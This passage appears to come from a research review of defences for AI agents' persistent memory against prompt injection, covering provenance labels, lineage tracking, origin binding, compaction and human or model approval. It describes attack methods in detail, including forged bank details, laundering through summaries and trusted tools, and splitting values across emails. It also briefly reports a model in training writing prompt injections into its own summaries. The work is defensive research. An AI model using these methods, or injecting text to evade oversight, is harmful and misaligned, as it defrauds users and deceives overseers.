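The proof goes step by step through a run, starting with an empty memory, which satisfies the condition. A value can reach a sensitive tool only if the user typed it, it was already approved for that tool, or it is passed by handle and approved on the spot. Each of these preserves the condition, so it holds after any number of steps.

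Reasoning Integrity concerns the planner's behaviour as a whole. Let ρ and ρ′ be two runs with the same typed input but possibly different untrusted content. D is the display transcript, a complete record of what the harness showed the user and what the user decided. B is the planner's behaviour, including its memory operations, its tool calls and the replies it received. Then

D(ρ) = D(ρ′) ⟹ B(ρ) = B(ρ′)

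If the two display transcripts are identical, the planner does the same things in both runs, whatever the hidden content. So an attacker can't change what the planner does without also changing the display transcript.

This is weaker than full noninterference, which would stop the agent from ever acting on outside information, even after the user approved it.

If one run uses Northfield's real bank details and another uses the forged ones, the harness shows the user a different account number in each. The transcripts therefore differ, and the theorem allows the payments to differ too. But suppose both runs show the same details, and the email in one also contains an instruction to forward the firm's files. If that instruction never appears on screen, the theorem guarantees that it has no effect on the planner.

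The proof compares the two runs step by step. Both planners start with the same information and make the same random choices, so they choose the same operation. If that operation displays nothing to the user, the reply is a fixed acknowledgement, a handle whose name doesn't depend on the hidden content, or text from trusted entries that are identical in both runs. If it displays something, the matching transcripts mean the user saw the same thing and made the same decision. Either way, the planners still have the same information at the next step. This argument would fail if recall gave a different reply for a missing entry than for an untrusted one.

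### What the proofs assume

Both theorems assume that:

- the harness labels every entry correctly according to its source;
- nobody can alter an entry once the harness has saved it;
- the display shows exactly the value that the tool will receive.

Action Integrity also assumes that whoever approves a value intends that exact value to go to that tool. A tired user or a language model that approves values on the user's behalf can break this assumption.

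Reasoning Integrity holds only if the two runs start from matching trusted memory and have the same typed input, random choices and order of events. It holds even if approvals are unwise. The typed input condition matters because a real user might read a false account number on screen and type it in, and PerMIT would then treat the number as trusted. Neither theorem covers a compromised harness or timing leaks, and neither shows that a trusted entry is true.

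Jiang and colleagues checked the core of both theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The checked version covers a single user, runs of any length, any planner strategy and any attack on the untrusted content. It also covers the claims that untrusted text reaches the planner only after approval and that handles always trigger confirmation.

Some parts have only a written proof, including comparisons that begin partway through a session and the way calls that process many values at once fit into a full run. The Lean proof also does not cover the analysis of memory shared between users.

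Lean verifies a mathematical model of the interface, and a company's harness may not match the model, just as the code for the label rule didn't fully match the rule.

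## Can untrusted content end up labelled as trusted?

PerMIT's proofs assume the harness labels every entry correctly. But a harness can mislabel content when it first arrives, or lose a correct label later, when the agent summarises the content or a tool repeats it. Under an old rule from computer security, anything derived from untrusted content stays untrusted, which prevents most of the later losses. The rule requires the harness to track what each entry came from, and it can leave an agent with very little memory it's allowed to act on.

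### Wrong labels at entry

The sender of an email can claim to be anyone, so the harness labels text by the channel it came through. It treats text from the chat box as the user's and text from the inbox as untrusted.

Untrusted content can be labelled as trusted when the user passes on someone else's words. If the user copies an email into the chat and asks for a reply, the email arrives through the user's channel. PerMIT treats pasted text as untrusted, but *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) counts it as the user's. The prefilled prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons also arrive through the user's channel, though someone else wrote them.

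Content can also be mislabelled as trusted because it came through a trusted tool. A bank's software may be genuine, but whoever sends a payment writes its description. In PPMF, a design from *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the "trusted tool" label means only that the bank's server sent the record. If the tool read outside data, its output counts as untrusted.

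That doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the tool, because everything the tool returns then gets the wrong label. Louck limits the damage by requiring two independent trusted sources before an outside value can drive an important action.

Xu and colleagues tested how labelling errors affect PPMF by corrupting its records in 726 test scenarios. With correct records, no attacks succeeded. When they forged the user's confirmation in 10% of cases, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they understated the risk of 10% of actions, 11.2% did. Attacks therefore succeeded about as often as the records were wrong, as one would expect from a gate that relies entirely on them. Deleting 20% of the source labels let no attacks through, because PPMF treats unlabelled entries as untrusted, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions then succeeded.

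### Three ways to launder a label

Even a correct label can disappear. Laundering is a transformation after which untrusted content appears trusted, and Louck describes three kinds.

In the Northfield case, the agent laundered the forged bank details itself when it saved them in its own summary.

Untrusted content can also end up labelled as trusted by passing through a trusted tool. If the agent saves the forged account number in the firm's supplier database and looks it up in April, the number comes back labelled as trusted because the database is a trusted tool.

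The attacker can also plant several fake items that support each other, such as an invoice, a letter from the bank and a reminder. A system that counts matching entries may treat them as confirmation, even though one person wrote all three.

Memory systems often give untrusted claims too much authority when summarising them, even when nobody is trying to make that happen. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 350 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the user states a fact or preference in one conversation, while in the other the same claim comes only from a tool result or the assistant, and the user never adopts it. They ran the pairs through seven ways of writing memories, most adapted from popular memory systems, on seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some memories gave an unapproved claim more authority than its source had. The exception,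 Mem0's classic instructions with GPT-5.5, saved none of the unapproved claims.

On average, the memory systems upgraded 17.8% of the unapproved claims, kept 8.2% with their source intact and left out the other 74%. These omissions hid much of the problem, because upgrades rose to 55.8% when the researchers told the models to keep the claim. Adding an instruction to preserve who made the claim and with how much certainty reduced upgrades to 9.9%.

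Once the source was gone, agents couldn't tell the two cases apart. Across seven models, they took the forbidden action 50.3% of the time and the matching permitted action 49.4% of the time. Mentioning the source in the memory's text lowered the rate of forbidden actions only to 40.5%. Attaching a separate, correct authority label lowered it to 5.8%, or 2.7% when the text also named the source. Even with the label, GPT-5.4 mini took the forbidden action 33.1% of the time when the text didn't name the source, so a label works much better if code enforces it.

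The agent itself can also be the source of this content. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tests agents whose permissions change over time and finds that their memory updates can create permissions that nobody granted. For example, an agent might record a one-off approval as a standing one.

Untrusted content can lose its label even when few attacks succeed. In one of the PPMF tests, a small model's summaries presented outside content as the user's history or something similar 99% of the time, but only 8.3% of attacks led to the harmful action. The mislabelled memories that didn't lead to that action stayed in the store.

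### The inheritance rule

The usual answer is to give derived content the label of its least trusted input. If an entry m comes from inputs x₁ to xₙ, and higher labels mean more trust, then

label(m) = min(label(x₁), …, label(xₙ))

Kenneth Biba's 1977 work on integrity in computer systems described the low-water-mark policy, in which anything that reads untrusted data becomes untrusted itself. The label rule in the Trojan Hippo experiments applies this policy to whole sessions.

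The rule covers all three kinds of laundering. A summary of an untrusted email is untrusted, and so is a database record that the agent filled in from such an email. Planting more items doesn't help the attacker, because the minimum of any number of untrusted labels is untrusted.

A note's inputs are hard to identify because the harness can record which entries were in the model's context when it wrote the note, but not which of them the model used. This leads to the trade-off Zou and colleagues describe between labelling too much and labelling too little.

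PPMF applies the rule to each claim separately. If a note contains an amount the user confirmed and an account number from an email, only the account number is labelled untrusted. The harness keeps these labels outside the note's text. When Xu and colleagues put the source information in the text and removed the gate, 97% to 100% of attacks succeeded in two of the tests.

### How MemLineage can lose a link

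*MemLineage* estimates how much each input mattered. Every memory entry carries a cryptographic signature and links to the entries it came from. The signature shows who wrote the entry, but that isn't enough because the agent itself wrote the laundered summary. The links are supposed to show where the content came from.

Each link from a parent entry p to a new entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1. Labels are numbers from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so here a higher number means less trust. The new entry gets the highest number among the parents whose links are stronger than a threshold τ:

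trust(c) = max trust(p), over parents p with w(p, c) > τ

If every link in a chain is above the threshold, an untrusted label at the start reaches the end. The proof just applies the formula one link at a time. But if no parent has a strong enough link, the new entry is labelled trusted by default.

The weights can come from a model that judges how much each parent influenced the new text. Suppose an agent summarises a web page, later summarises the summary, and so on, and the judge becomes less confident each time. *MemLineage* works through a case in which the weight at step K is 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1):

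| Step | Link weight | Label survives at τ = 0.10 | At τ = 0.30 | At τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.63 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.31 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.22 | Yes | No | No |

With a threshold of 0.30, the label survives four summaries and disappears at the fifth, when the weight falls to 0.22. The harness now treats the text as trusted, even though it may still contain the attacker's account number. A developer who tested only one summary would have missed this. These weights are made up for illustration, so they don't show how quickly a real judge's confidence would fall.

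An attacker can also try to weaken a link, for instance by surrounding the planted text with trusted material that seems to explain the summary better. At the same threshold, the attack succeeded with a link strength of 0.20 but failed with 0.50. It also succeeded if the agent saved a note without recording its parent.

*MemLineage* has a strict mode for these cases. It follows every link with a positive weight and refuses sensitive actions based on entries that have no recorded parent. This refusal also blocks a reminder that the user saved directly, since it has no parent either.

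The main experiments avoided weak links by giving every retrieved entry a weight of 1. With that setting, *MemLineage* blocked all three kinds of attack in a scripted test, while signatures alone blocked one. In a small test, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with *MemLineage*.

### Binding authority to origin

Louck argues that the links are the weak point because an attacker can influence them. Louck's design, TMA-NM, fixes each entry's permissions according to its origin when the harness saves it. Content from the user or a trusted tool can drive actions, the agent's own notes can inform answers, and outside content can't authorise anything. Anything derived from outside content keeps the outside label, however it is later worded.

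The harness labels a tool's result as untrusted if any argument or memory entry that goes into the call is untrusted. It doesn't follow data through the tool's code. Before an important action, the harness checks where the relevant value, such as an account number, came from.

Louck compared five defences on eight models. Each laundering figure is an average over the three kinds:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded |
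|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% |
| Following derivation links | 0% | 47% |
| Single-session information flow control | 84% | 68% |
| Binding authority to origin (TMA-NM) | 0% | 0% |

Content scoring stopped every direct attack, but it stopped no more laundering attacks than having no defence did. Following links stopped attacks that relied on several planted items, because those items still had their untrusted links. It failed against many summaries and repeated tool results.

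Louck also tested TMA-NM on Mem0, which rewrites content before saving it. The attack succeeded in 50% of 96 trials without the defense and in none with it. The labels survived because the harness kept its own record of them, which Mem0 couldn't rewrite.

### The three theorems

Louck calls a defence malleable if laundering can raise the authority it gives to an entry. Let D(x) be the authority that the defence gives to entry x. The defence is malleable if there is some entry x and some series of laundering steps τ for which

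D(τ(x)) > D(x)

The first theorem is that any defence based on an entry's content, or on links that can be worked out from that content, is malleable and lets through at least one attack. The second is that turning off origin binding when an entry is written makes the model insecure. The third is that origin binding is secure if outside information can gain authority only through independent trusted sources or a new approval from the user.

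All three theorems are about a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. A model checker, a program that explores a system's possible states, was used to test them. For the first theorem, it found an attack in which an outsider's text enters memory, the agent paraphrases it and the paraphrase authorises an action. For the third, it found no violation in any of the 3,270 states the system could reach.

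Real agents have far more than three memories. Louck therefore had the checker confirm that no single step can take the system from a secure state to an insecure one, including from states it would never normally reach. Louck then argued by hand that the size of the memory and the number of sessions make no difference. This seems reasonable, because none of the steps refers to a particular slot or session, but the checker verified only the small version.

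The second theorem shows only that TMA-NM needs origin binding within this model. It leaves open whether a different design, such as one that never lets the planner read untrusted memory, would also need it.

### Was the comparison fair?

Louck acknowledges that the theorems and experiments assume the harness knows each entry's true origin. This assumption also strongly affects the comparison between TMA-NM and the rival defences, because Louck built all of them.

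The rival information flow defence treats all retrieved memory entries as clean, wherever they came from, so it did exactly as badly as no defence. The original single-session systems weren't presented as covering persistent memory, so this result shows only that they would need extending to cover it.

The lineage rival trusts an entry if no link to an untrusted source remains, and the summary attack removes that link. TMA-NM receives the entry with its untrusted origin still attached, so the test in effect gives TMA-NM information that it withholds from the rival. *MemLineage* would probably have kept the link if its weights had been set to 1, as they were in its own main experiments.

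Louck tested a stricter lineage rule on three models, which blocked any action whose source was unclear. The success rate of summary attacks fell from 78% to zero, but 74% of attacks through a trusted tool still worked because the value had a real link to that tool. The rule also blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear. These results are better evidence for Louck's argument because they show that changing the default isn't enough. A lineage system that also marked tool outputs as untrusted when their inputs were untrusted would stop the remaining attacks, although Louck would then count it as a version of origin binding.

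A harness may also fail to work out which value the agent used. Some of Louck's supporting tests matched values by their text, so an attacker could evade the matching by disguising a value. For example, an attacker could put half an account number in each of two emails and leave the model to join the halves. Louck leaves full tracking of such values to future work.

### Taking trust back

A correct label can also go out of date. Suppose the firm approves Northfield's new bank details in March and discovers in May that the invoice was forged. By then the account number is in the original note, the record of April's payment and perhaps several summaries, so deleting the note doesn't remove the other copies.

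*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to withdraw trust from all of them at once. Every piece of the agent's memory would carry a record of its owner, where the agent may use it, where it came from and what it may be used to justify. The design is named after the memory management unit, the hardware that checks a program's permission each time it uses a region of memory. Nobody has built ClawMMU yet, so there are no test results.

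Each source also has a counter that starts at 0. A summary records the counter of every source it draws on, directly or indirectly. If the user revokes the forged invoice, its counter goes to 1. The next time the agent retrieves a summary that recorded 0 for the invoice, the harness detects the mismatch and stops trusting the summary's label, so it doesn't have to find every copy in advance.

The current counters are kept outside the agent's saved checkpoints, because restoring the agent to its April state would otherwise also restore its trust in the invoice. Revocation can't recover money the firm has already paid, and Hu and colleagues list actions taken before a revocation as an open problem.

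By their account, TMA-NM and *MemLineage* carry labels through memory but can't revoke what the agent has derived from a source. ClawMMU is also stricter about summaries. It treats the model itself as an untrusted input because injected text can steer what the model writes. Everything the model writes to memory therefore stays at the lowest trust level until the owner approves it. This avoids guessing which inputs influenced a note, but the agent can't act on its own notes without approval.

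### What happens when a long conversation is compacted

Agents also write summaries in the middle of a session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation nears the limit, the harness has a model summarize the earlier part and continues from that summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes versions of this process, called compaction, in Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code. The summary can lose a constraint set by the user, such as a request to check before paying a new account. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) studies how such constraints disappear, and compares a general summary prompt with one that has a section for them.

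Compaction can also change who appears to have said something. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and the harness inserted the summary as a user message every time. Any text from emails or web pages that the summary contains therefore appears where the user's words normally go.

This matters for defences that set an agent's permissions based on the user's request. In Progent, for example, a model reads the request and writes a policy listing the allowed tool calls, and ordinary code enforces that policy. After compaction, that model reads the summary as if it were the user's request.

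In the clearest test, the user gives the landlord's account number and asks the agent what a notice says. The attacker's notice states a different account number as plain data, with no instruction. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. The policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When GPT-5.5 wrote the policy, the rate was 59%. A policy that came from the user's own messages never allowed the payment. When GPT-5.4 mini continued from the summary, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

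A separate test shows that the summary's position causes the problem. The policy named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases when the summary was in a user message, but didn't change in any of 28 cases when the same kind of summary was in a tool result.

Progent normally writes one policy at the start of a session, and later summaries can't affect that policy. Fei and colleagues had it write a new policy for each request instead, because the agent completed the second task in only 7 of 60 sessions with a fixed policy, compared with 41 of 60 with per-request policies. So their result applies to long-running agents whose permissions have to change with new requests.

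### Why a better summary isn't enough

When the attacker's account or address came in an injected instruction, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 flagged it in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. They mostly didn't flag it when the attacker wrote it as ordinary data.

Fei and colleagues prove a limit on what any system can do if it sees only text and not who wrote it. Let p_L be the chance that it accepts a value when a legitimate source wrote the record, and p_A the chance when an attacker did. Then

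p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of the text in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The inequality holds because the system applies the same procedure to the text in both cases, so the distributions of its decisions can't differ by more than P_L and P_A do.

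If a forged notice looks exactly like a real one, the distance is 0, and the system accepts both equally often. A filter has the same problem with the forged Northfield details, and a better summary prompt can't solve it.

The researchers' solution is to give the agent and the policy writer different text:

1. When a user message arrives, the harness numbers it and adds a cryptographic tag.
2. At compaction, the harness copies all the tagged messages word for word. The agent still gets the summary.
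3. Before anyone writes a new policy, a gate checks the tags, the order and that no message is missing. The policy writer then sees only the user's messages. If any check fails, the agent can't call tools.

In 40 attacked sessions without the gate, seven attacks succeeded and the agent completed nine of the users' tasks. With the gate and the same summary, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 13 tasks. It completed 19 when the harness also moved the summary to a tool result, but 27 with no compaction.

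The gate can't help if the user says to pay whatever account the notice gives, because the user has then let the notice determine the account. Anything the user pastes in also gets a tag.

OpenAI changed Codex's safety reviewer in October 2026 to attribute these summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues found that a simple filter of this kind worked as well as their gate while everything stayed inside one program. But when the harness saved messages to a file that the agent could edit, an attacker could replay old messages or insert text that was reloaded as the user's. Claude Code's project instruction files pose a similar risk, because an agent may be able to edit a file that the next session loads as a user message.

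Fei and colleagues cite two other attacks that use compression, Relink and FragFuse. Both build a malicious instruction out of pieces that look harmless until the system compresses them, so a check before compression may find nothing. They also cite a September 2026 OpenAI report that a model in training wrote prompt injections into its own compaction summaries. Treating the model as an untrusted input, as ClawMMU does, would cover both these attacks and injections the model writes itself.

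### When almost everything is untrusted

The simplest way to apply the inheritance rule is to give every memory the lowest label found anywhere in the conversation. When Zhan and colleagues tested this, forbidden actions fell from 50.3% to 5.1%, but permitted ones also fell, from 49.4% to 5.1%. In a full run from conversation to tool call, the agent took neither forbidden nor permitted actions. Almost every useful conversation includes a tool result, so almost every memory becomes untrusted.

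More precise labels let many more legitimate actions through. *MemLineage* describes 13 legitimate actions, including payments and emails, in which trusted and untrusted content appeared together. Labelling the context as a whole blocked all 13. Checking each argument separately allowed nine of them and still kept out every value from the attacker. In some of the nine, the harness replaced the attacker's value with a trusted one. For example, if the firm had Northfield's real account number on file, the harness could use it and let the payment go ahead.

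TMA-NM has this drawback too, although it allowed 100% of the legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed. When a legitimate action relied on an unconfirmed outside value, it always stopped and asked the user. ClawMMU would also ask fairly often. Even a standing permission to pay the rent each month would apply only if nothing untrusted had entered the context.

Zhan and colleagues had a model pick the message that best supported each memory's claim. Code then labelled the memory according to whether that message came from the user, the assistant or a tool, so the user had no extra work to do. Of 4,453 memories, 98.7% were labelled correctly and 0.6% were given too much authority. In the full run, forbidden actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while permitted ones stayed at about 40%. However, the test conversations followed fixed templates, so it's unclear how the model would do against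 an attacker who wrote text to make it pick the wrong message.

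## How does outside information become trusted, and can an attacker exploit that step?

Suppose Northfield Paper really does change banks and emails the firm its new account number. The agent needs that number to pay the next invoice. If everything that arrives by email stays untrusted, the agent can never make the payment. A useful agent therefore needs some form of endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat a particular untrusted value as trusted.

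The decision to trust outside information can come from the user, another model, several trusted sources that agree, or many users whose approvals add up. This decision is an obvious target because once an attacker gets a false value endorsed, the system trusts it by design, and the attacker doesn't need to defeat the labels or the isolation.

Louck measured how this step affects agents' ability to complete legitimate tasks. TMA-NM, the design that fixes an entry's authority by its origin, allows an outside value to determine an important action only if independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves it. With this route, agents completed 96% of legitimate tasks, averaged over eight models. Without it, they completed 77%. No attacks succeeded in either case. The drop depends on how many of the benchmark's tasks needed outside information, so it could be larger or smaller at a real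 firm.

### What does an approval cover?

In PerMIT, the design that keeps untrusted text away from the planner, an approval covers an exact value and tool, regardless of the purpose, the task, the time or the field of the tool call. It lasts for as long as the harness keeps the approved copy. Jiang and colleagues made approvals reusable so that users wouldn't have to answer the same question twice.

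An attacker could exploit this by making the forged invoice small, say £15, so that the user may approve the account number without much thought. If a £9,000 invoice then arrives in December, the harness may still have to confirm the amount, but the account number is already approved. The agent can also combine values that the user approved separately, and nobody has to review the combination.

In TMA-NM, by contrast, the user's approval works once, for one tool, one value and one amount, and it becomes void if the agent changes the account number before paying. Approving the £15 payment would therefore not authorize the £9,000 one. The disadvantage is that the user has to approve again every time.

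Even single-use approvals can fail to prevent harm that comes from a sequence of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Copying a customer list into a shared folder may be fine, and so may giving a contractor access to that folder, but a user who sees the requests an hour apart may not notice that together they give the contractor the list.

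### How carefully do people check?

The evidence so far suggests that human approval is not a very reliable safeguard. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

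Anthropic published this study to explain why it was replacing most of those prompts with an automated check. The testers also had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. But real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, though at that rate users carefully refuse at most 3% of prompts.

People from outside the software industry did better in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* They supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the excessive ones. Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly postponed the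 decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that came up.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

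People also tend not to notice when an agent is misleading them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic jobs, such as choosing a candidate from a set of CVs, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. People's confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have caught a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent, and they were often highly confident while missing hidden defects.

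None of these studies tested a false bank account number in a confirmation window. Such a number may be harder to catch than a dangerous command because it doesn't look wrong. To check it, the user would have to call Northfield, using a phone number the firm already had. Li, Dai and colleagues found that warnings work best when they interrupt the user and are easy to check, and a phone call takes effort. A harness could at least show the old account number beside the new one.

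Asking users fewer but bigger questions might also help. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. In PerMIT's tests on ordinary tasks, the harness asked for confirmation about once per task. At that rate, an assistant that handles dozens of tasks a day could soon reach the number of prompts at which Anthropic's testers were missing almost everything.

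### Can a model do the checking?

In Anthropic's study, an automated check by a model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its block rate stayed the same however long the session was.

Jiang and colleagues tried several ways of answering PerMIT's confirmation requests on the Trojan Hippo benchmark, in which a planted email later gets the agent to send the user's private details to the attacker. One set-up accepted every request. Another always gave the correct answer, as an ideal user would. The others used the agent's own model (self-verification) or one of two small Qwen models, with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters. These are the attack success rates, with the undefended memory designs for comparison:

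| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, explicit list | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| No defence, Mem0 | 0% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| No defence, RAG | 0% | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| No defence, sliding window | 0% | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| PerMIT, every request accepted | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| PerMIT, ideal user | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PerMIT, self-verification | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
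| PerMIT, either small Qwen model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack without any defence, so its results can't show whether PerMIT helps. The most striking change was in Kimi, where the attack success rate fell from 80% to 10% when PerMIT accepted everything. The drop came from isolation rather than judgement, because the planner never reads the planted instruction and so has no reason to email the attacker. The researchers therefore added a direct test in which they tried to pass an address from untrusted memory to the email tool. Even then, the quarantined model sometimes returned clean text or refused.

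This also means the verifying models had very few attacks left to stop. With Sonnet and GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded even when PerMIT accepted everything. With GLM-5 and Kimi, the 10% of attacks that succeeded would be two each if PerMIT's runs used the benchmark's usual 20 cases. Jiang and colleagues also found no successful attacks on three further models, with the ideal user or any of the verifying models. Without a defence, attacks on one of the three, Gemma 4 31B, succeeded up to 75% of the time.

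The choice of verifier made more difference to usefulness. The table gives the arithmetic mean and then the harmonic mean over the benchmark's seven types of ordinary task:

| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, RAG | 86% / 82% | 73% / 67% | 68% / 54% | 99% / 99% |
| Every request accepted, or ideal user | 97% / 96% | 93% / 91% | 91% / 90% | 89% / 86% |
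| Self-verification | 93% / 90% | 88% / 87% | 91% / 89% | 83% / 79% |
| Qwen, 2 billion parameters | 87% / 80% | 83% / 77% | 78% / 67% | 79% / 73% |
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters | 83% / 77% | 84% / 78% | 71% / 50% | 84% / 80% |

PerMIT makes agents more useful than undefended RAG does on three of the four models, but the gain may come from better search rather than from confirmation, because PerMIT replaces the whole memory system. With GPT-5.4, PerMIT scored 10 points lower on the arithmetic mean, even with an ideal user.

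The small models also wrongly rejected some legitimate requests. The larger Qwen model rejected 32% of them when it worked with Kimi but only 8% with GLM-5. It did better than the smaller one with some agents and worse with others, so a developer would have to test each pairing of model and agent.

Trojan Hippo is also a fairly easy case for a verifier, because the user asks for advice about savings and the agent tries to email a stranger. A forged account number is much harder to catch when the user did request the payment, because the action matches the request. Like a filter, the verifier can't check whether Northfield has changed banks. It also reads the value it is judging, so an attacker could write text to mislead it. Jiang and colleagues haven't tested attacks that adapt in this way.

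Claude Code's automated check avoids some of this by reading only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes tool results and the agent's explanations, either of which might mislead the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated an earlier or vaguer approval as covering the action. For example, a user who said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hadn't approved overwriting the project's history.

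### Requiring independent sources to agree

TMA-NM can sometimes act without asking the user. When the account number for a payment comes from untrusted memory, the harness counts the independent trusted sources that confirm it. If at least k do, the payment goes ahead. Otherwise, the harness asks the user.

Louck varied k and the number of sources available. The table shows how many legitimate actions went ahead without a question to the user:

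| Sources available | k = 1 | k = 2 (default) | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Three | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Four | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This follows from the rule, which lets an action pass whenever at least k sources are available. No attacks succeeded at any setting, including k = 1, because the attacker in this test controlled no trusted source. Louck still calls k = 1 insecure because one compromised source would defeat it.

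A separate test gave the attacker control of some sources. With k = 2, no attacks succeeded when the attacker controlled one source, but 67% succeeded when the attacker controlled two independent sources. Raising k to 3 reduced that rate to zero.

Two sources count as independent only if they have different identities, different administrators and no shared supply of data. The firm's supplier register and the bank's confirmation service might qualify, but two services from the same vendor wouldn't. When Louck's attacker compromised two sources that shared an administrator, simply counting sources let through 67% of attacks. TMA-NM treated them as a single source and let through none. TMA-NM can do this only if it has information about the connection, so a hidden dependency could still let one false record count twice.

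If these sources are sound, the rule would stop the agent from paying the forged Northfield account on its own. But it would do little to help when a supplier really changes banks. The supplier register would still list the old account number, so at most the bank could confirm the new one, and with k = 2 the agent would have to ask the user. Agreement works best for information that several organisations already hold. Louck doesn't know how often two independent sources exist for routine actions. Louck recommends k = 2 for routine, reversible actions, at least 3 for large payments and other actions that are hard to undo, and fresh approval from the user for the riskiest.

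### Adding up approvals from many users

PerMIT can also share memory between users. The harness logs each approval with the exact content and tool, so approvals from different people can accumulate on the same entry. In Jiang and colleagues' design, an entry becomes "community-confirmed" once ten users have approved it, and later users can then rely on it without being asked for approval.

A rejection freezes the entry's progress and flags it. Up to 31 of the next eligible users who need the entry then act as a panel. Twenty acceptances clear the entry, and 12 rejections remove it from the shared memory. A single mistaken or malicious rejection therefore can't delete a useful entry.

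A poisoned entry can become community-confirmed in two ways. Either every honest user who reviews it on the way to the threshold misses the problem, or someone objects and the panel wrongly clears it. Let q be the chance that an honest reviewer catches the poison, N the approvals needed, f the number of identities the attacker controls and s the number of those that can sit on the panel. For a panel of n people that needs m acceptances, the chance of success in one attempt is at most

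(1 − q)^(N − f) + Pr(X ≥ m − s)

where X is the number of honest panel members who accept the entry, out of n − s, each with probability 1 − q. Jiang and colleagues take q = 0.6, N = 10, f = 2, s = 1, n = 31 and m = 20. The first term is 0.4⁸, or about 0.066%. The second is the chance that at least 19 of 30 honest panel members accept the poison, about 0.83%. Together they give 0.896%.

Most of the risk comes from the panel, so requiring more than ten approvals would barely lower the total. The bound also applies to one attempt at a time and assumes the attacker has only two identities. An attacker with ten could supply all the approvals alone, so the system needs some way to make identities scarce.

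The 60% catch rate is an assumption, and it has to hold even for the least careful group of users that the attacker could target. Yan's participants came close, blocking 59.6% of excessive actions when they judged each one, but that is an average. If reviewers caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the first term alone would be 0.864⁸, or about 31%. The panel would also almost always let the poison through, so the formula would give more than 100% and guarantee nothing.

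Reviewers may also make the same mistakes. The 60% has to hold for each new reviewer even after earlier ones have missed the poison, which is unlikely if they all use the same model or trust the same website. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, correlated errors made the panel more likely both to promote poison and to remove good entries. If every reviewer always reaches the same verdict, ten approvals provide no more evidence than one, and the poison gets through 40% of the time. The researchers recommend drawing reviewers from different models and groups of users.

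In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing cut the approvals each person had to give by 38%. Jiang and colleagues also had groups of up to 90 agents build a shared store of knowledge about telecom support, with no people involved. With 90 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score on new tasks rose from 0.65 with no shared knowledge to 0.80 with the community-confirmed entries. It reached 0.88 with all the entries, including unconfirmed ones, so the approval process seems to have held back some useful knowledge.

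The researchers submitted 12 poisoned entries to these communities, and none became community-confirmed. But each community used a single model family to write, check and review everything, and shared blind spots matter most in that setup. The test also measured only promotion to the trusted tier, so it doesn't show whether individual agents accepted a poisoned entry for their own use.

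## What can untrusted memory still influence when the planner cannot read it?

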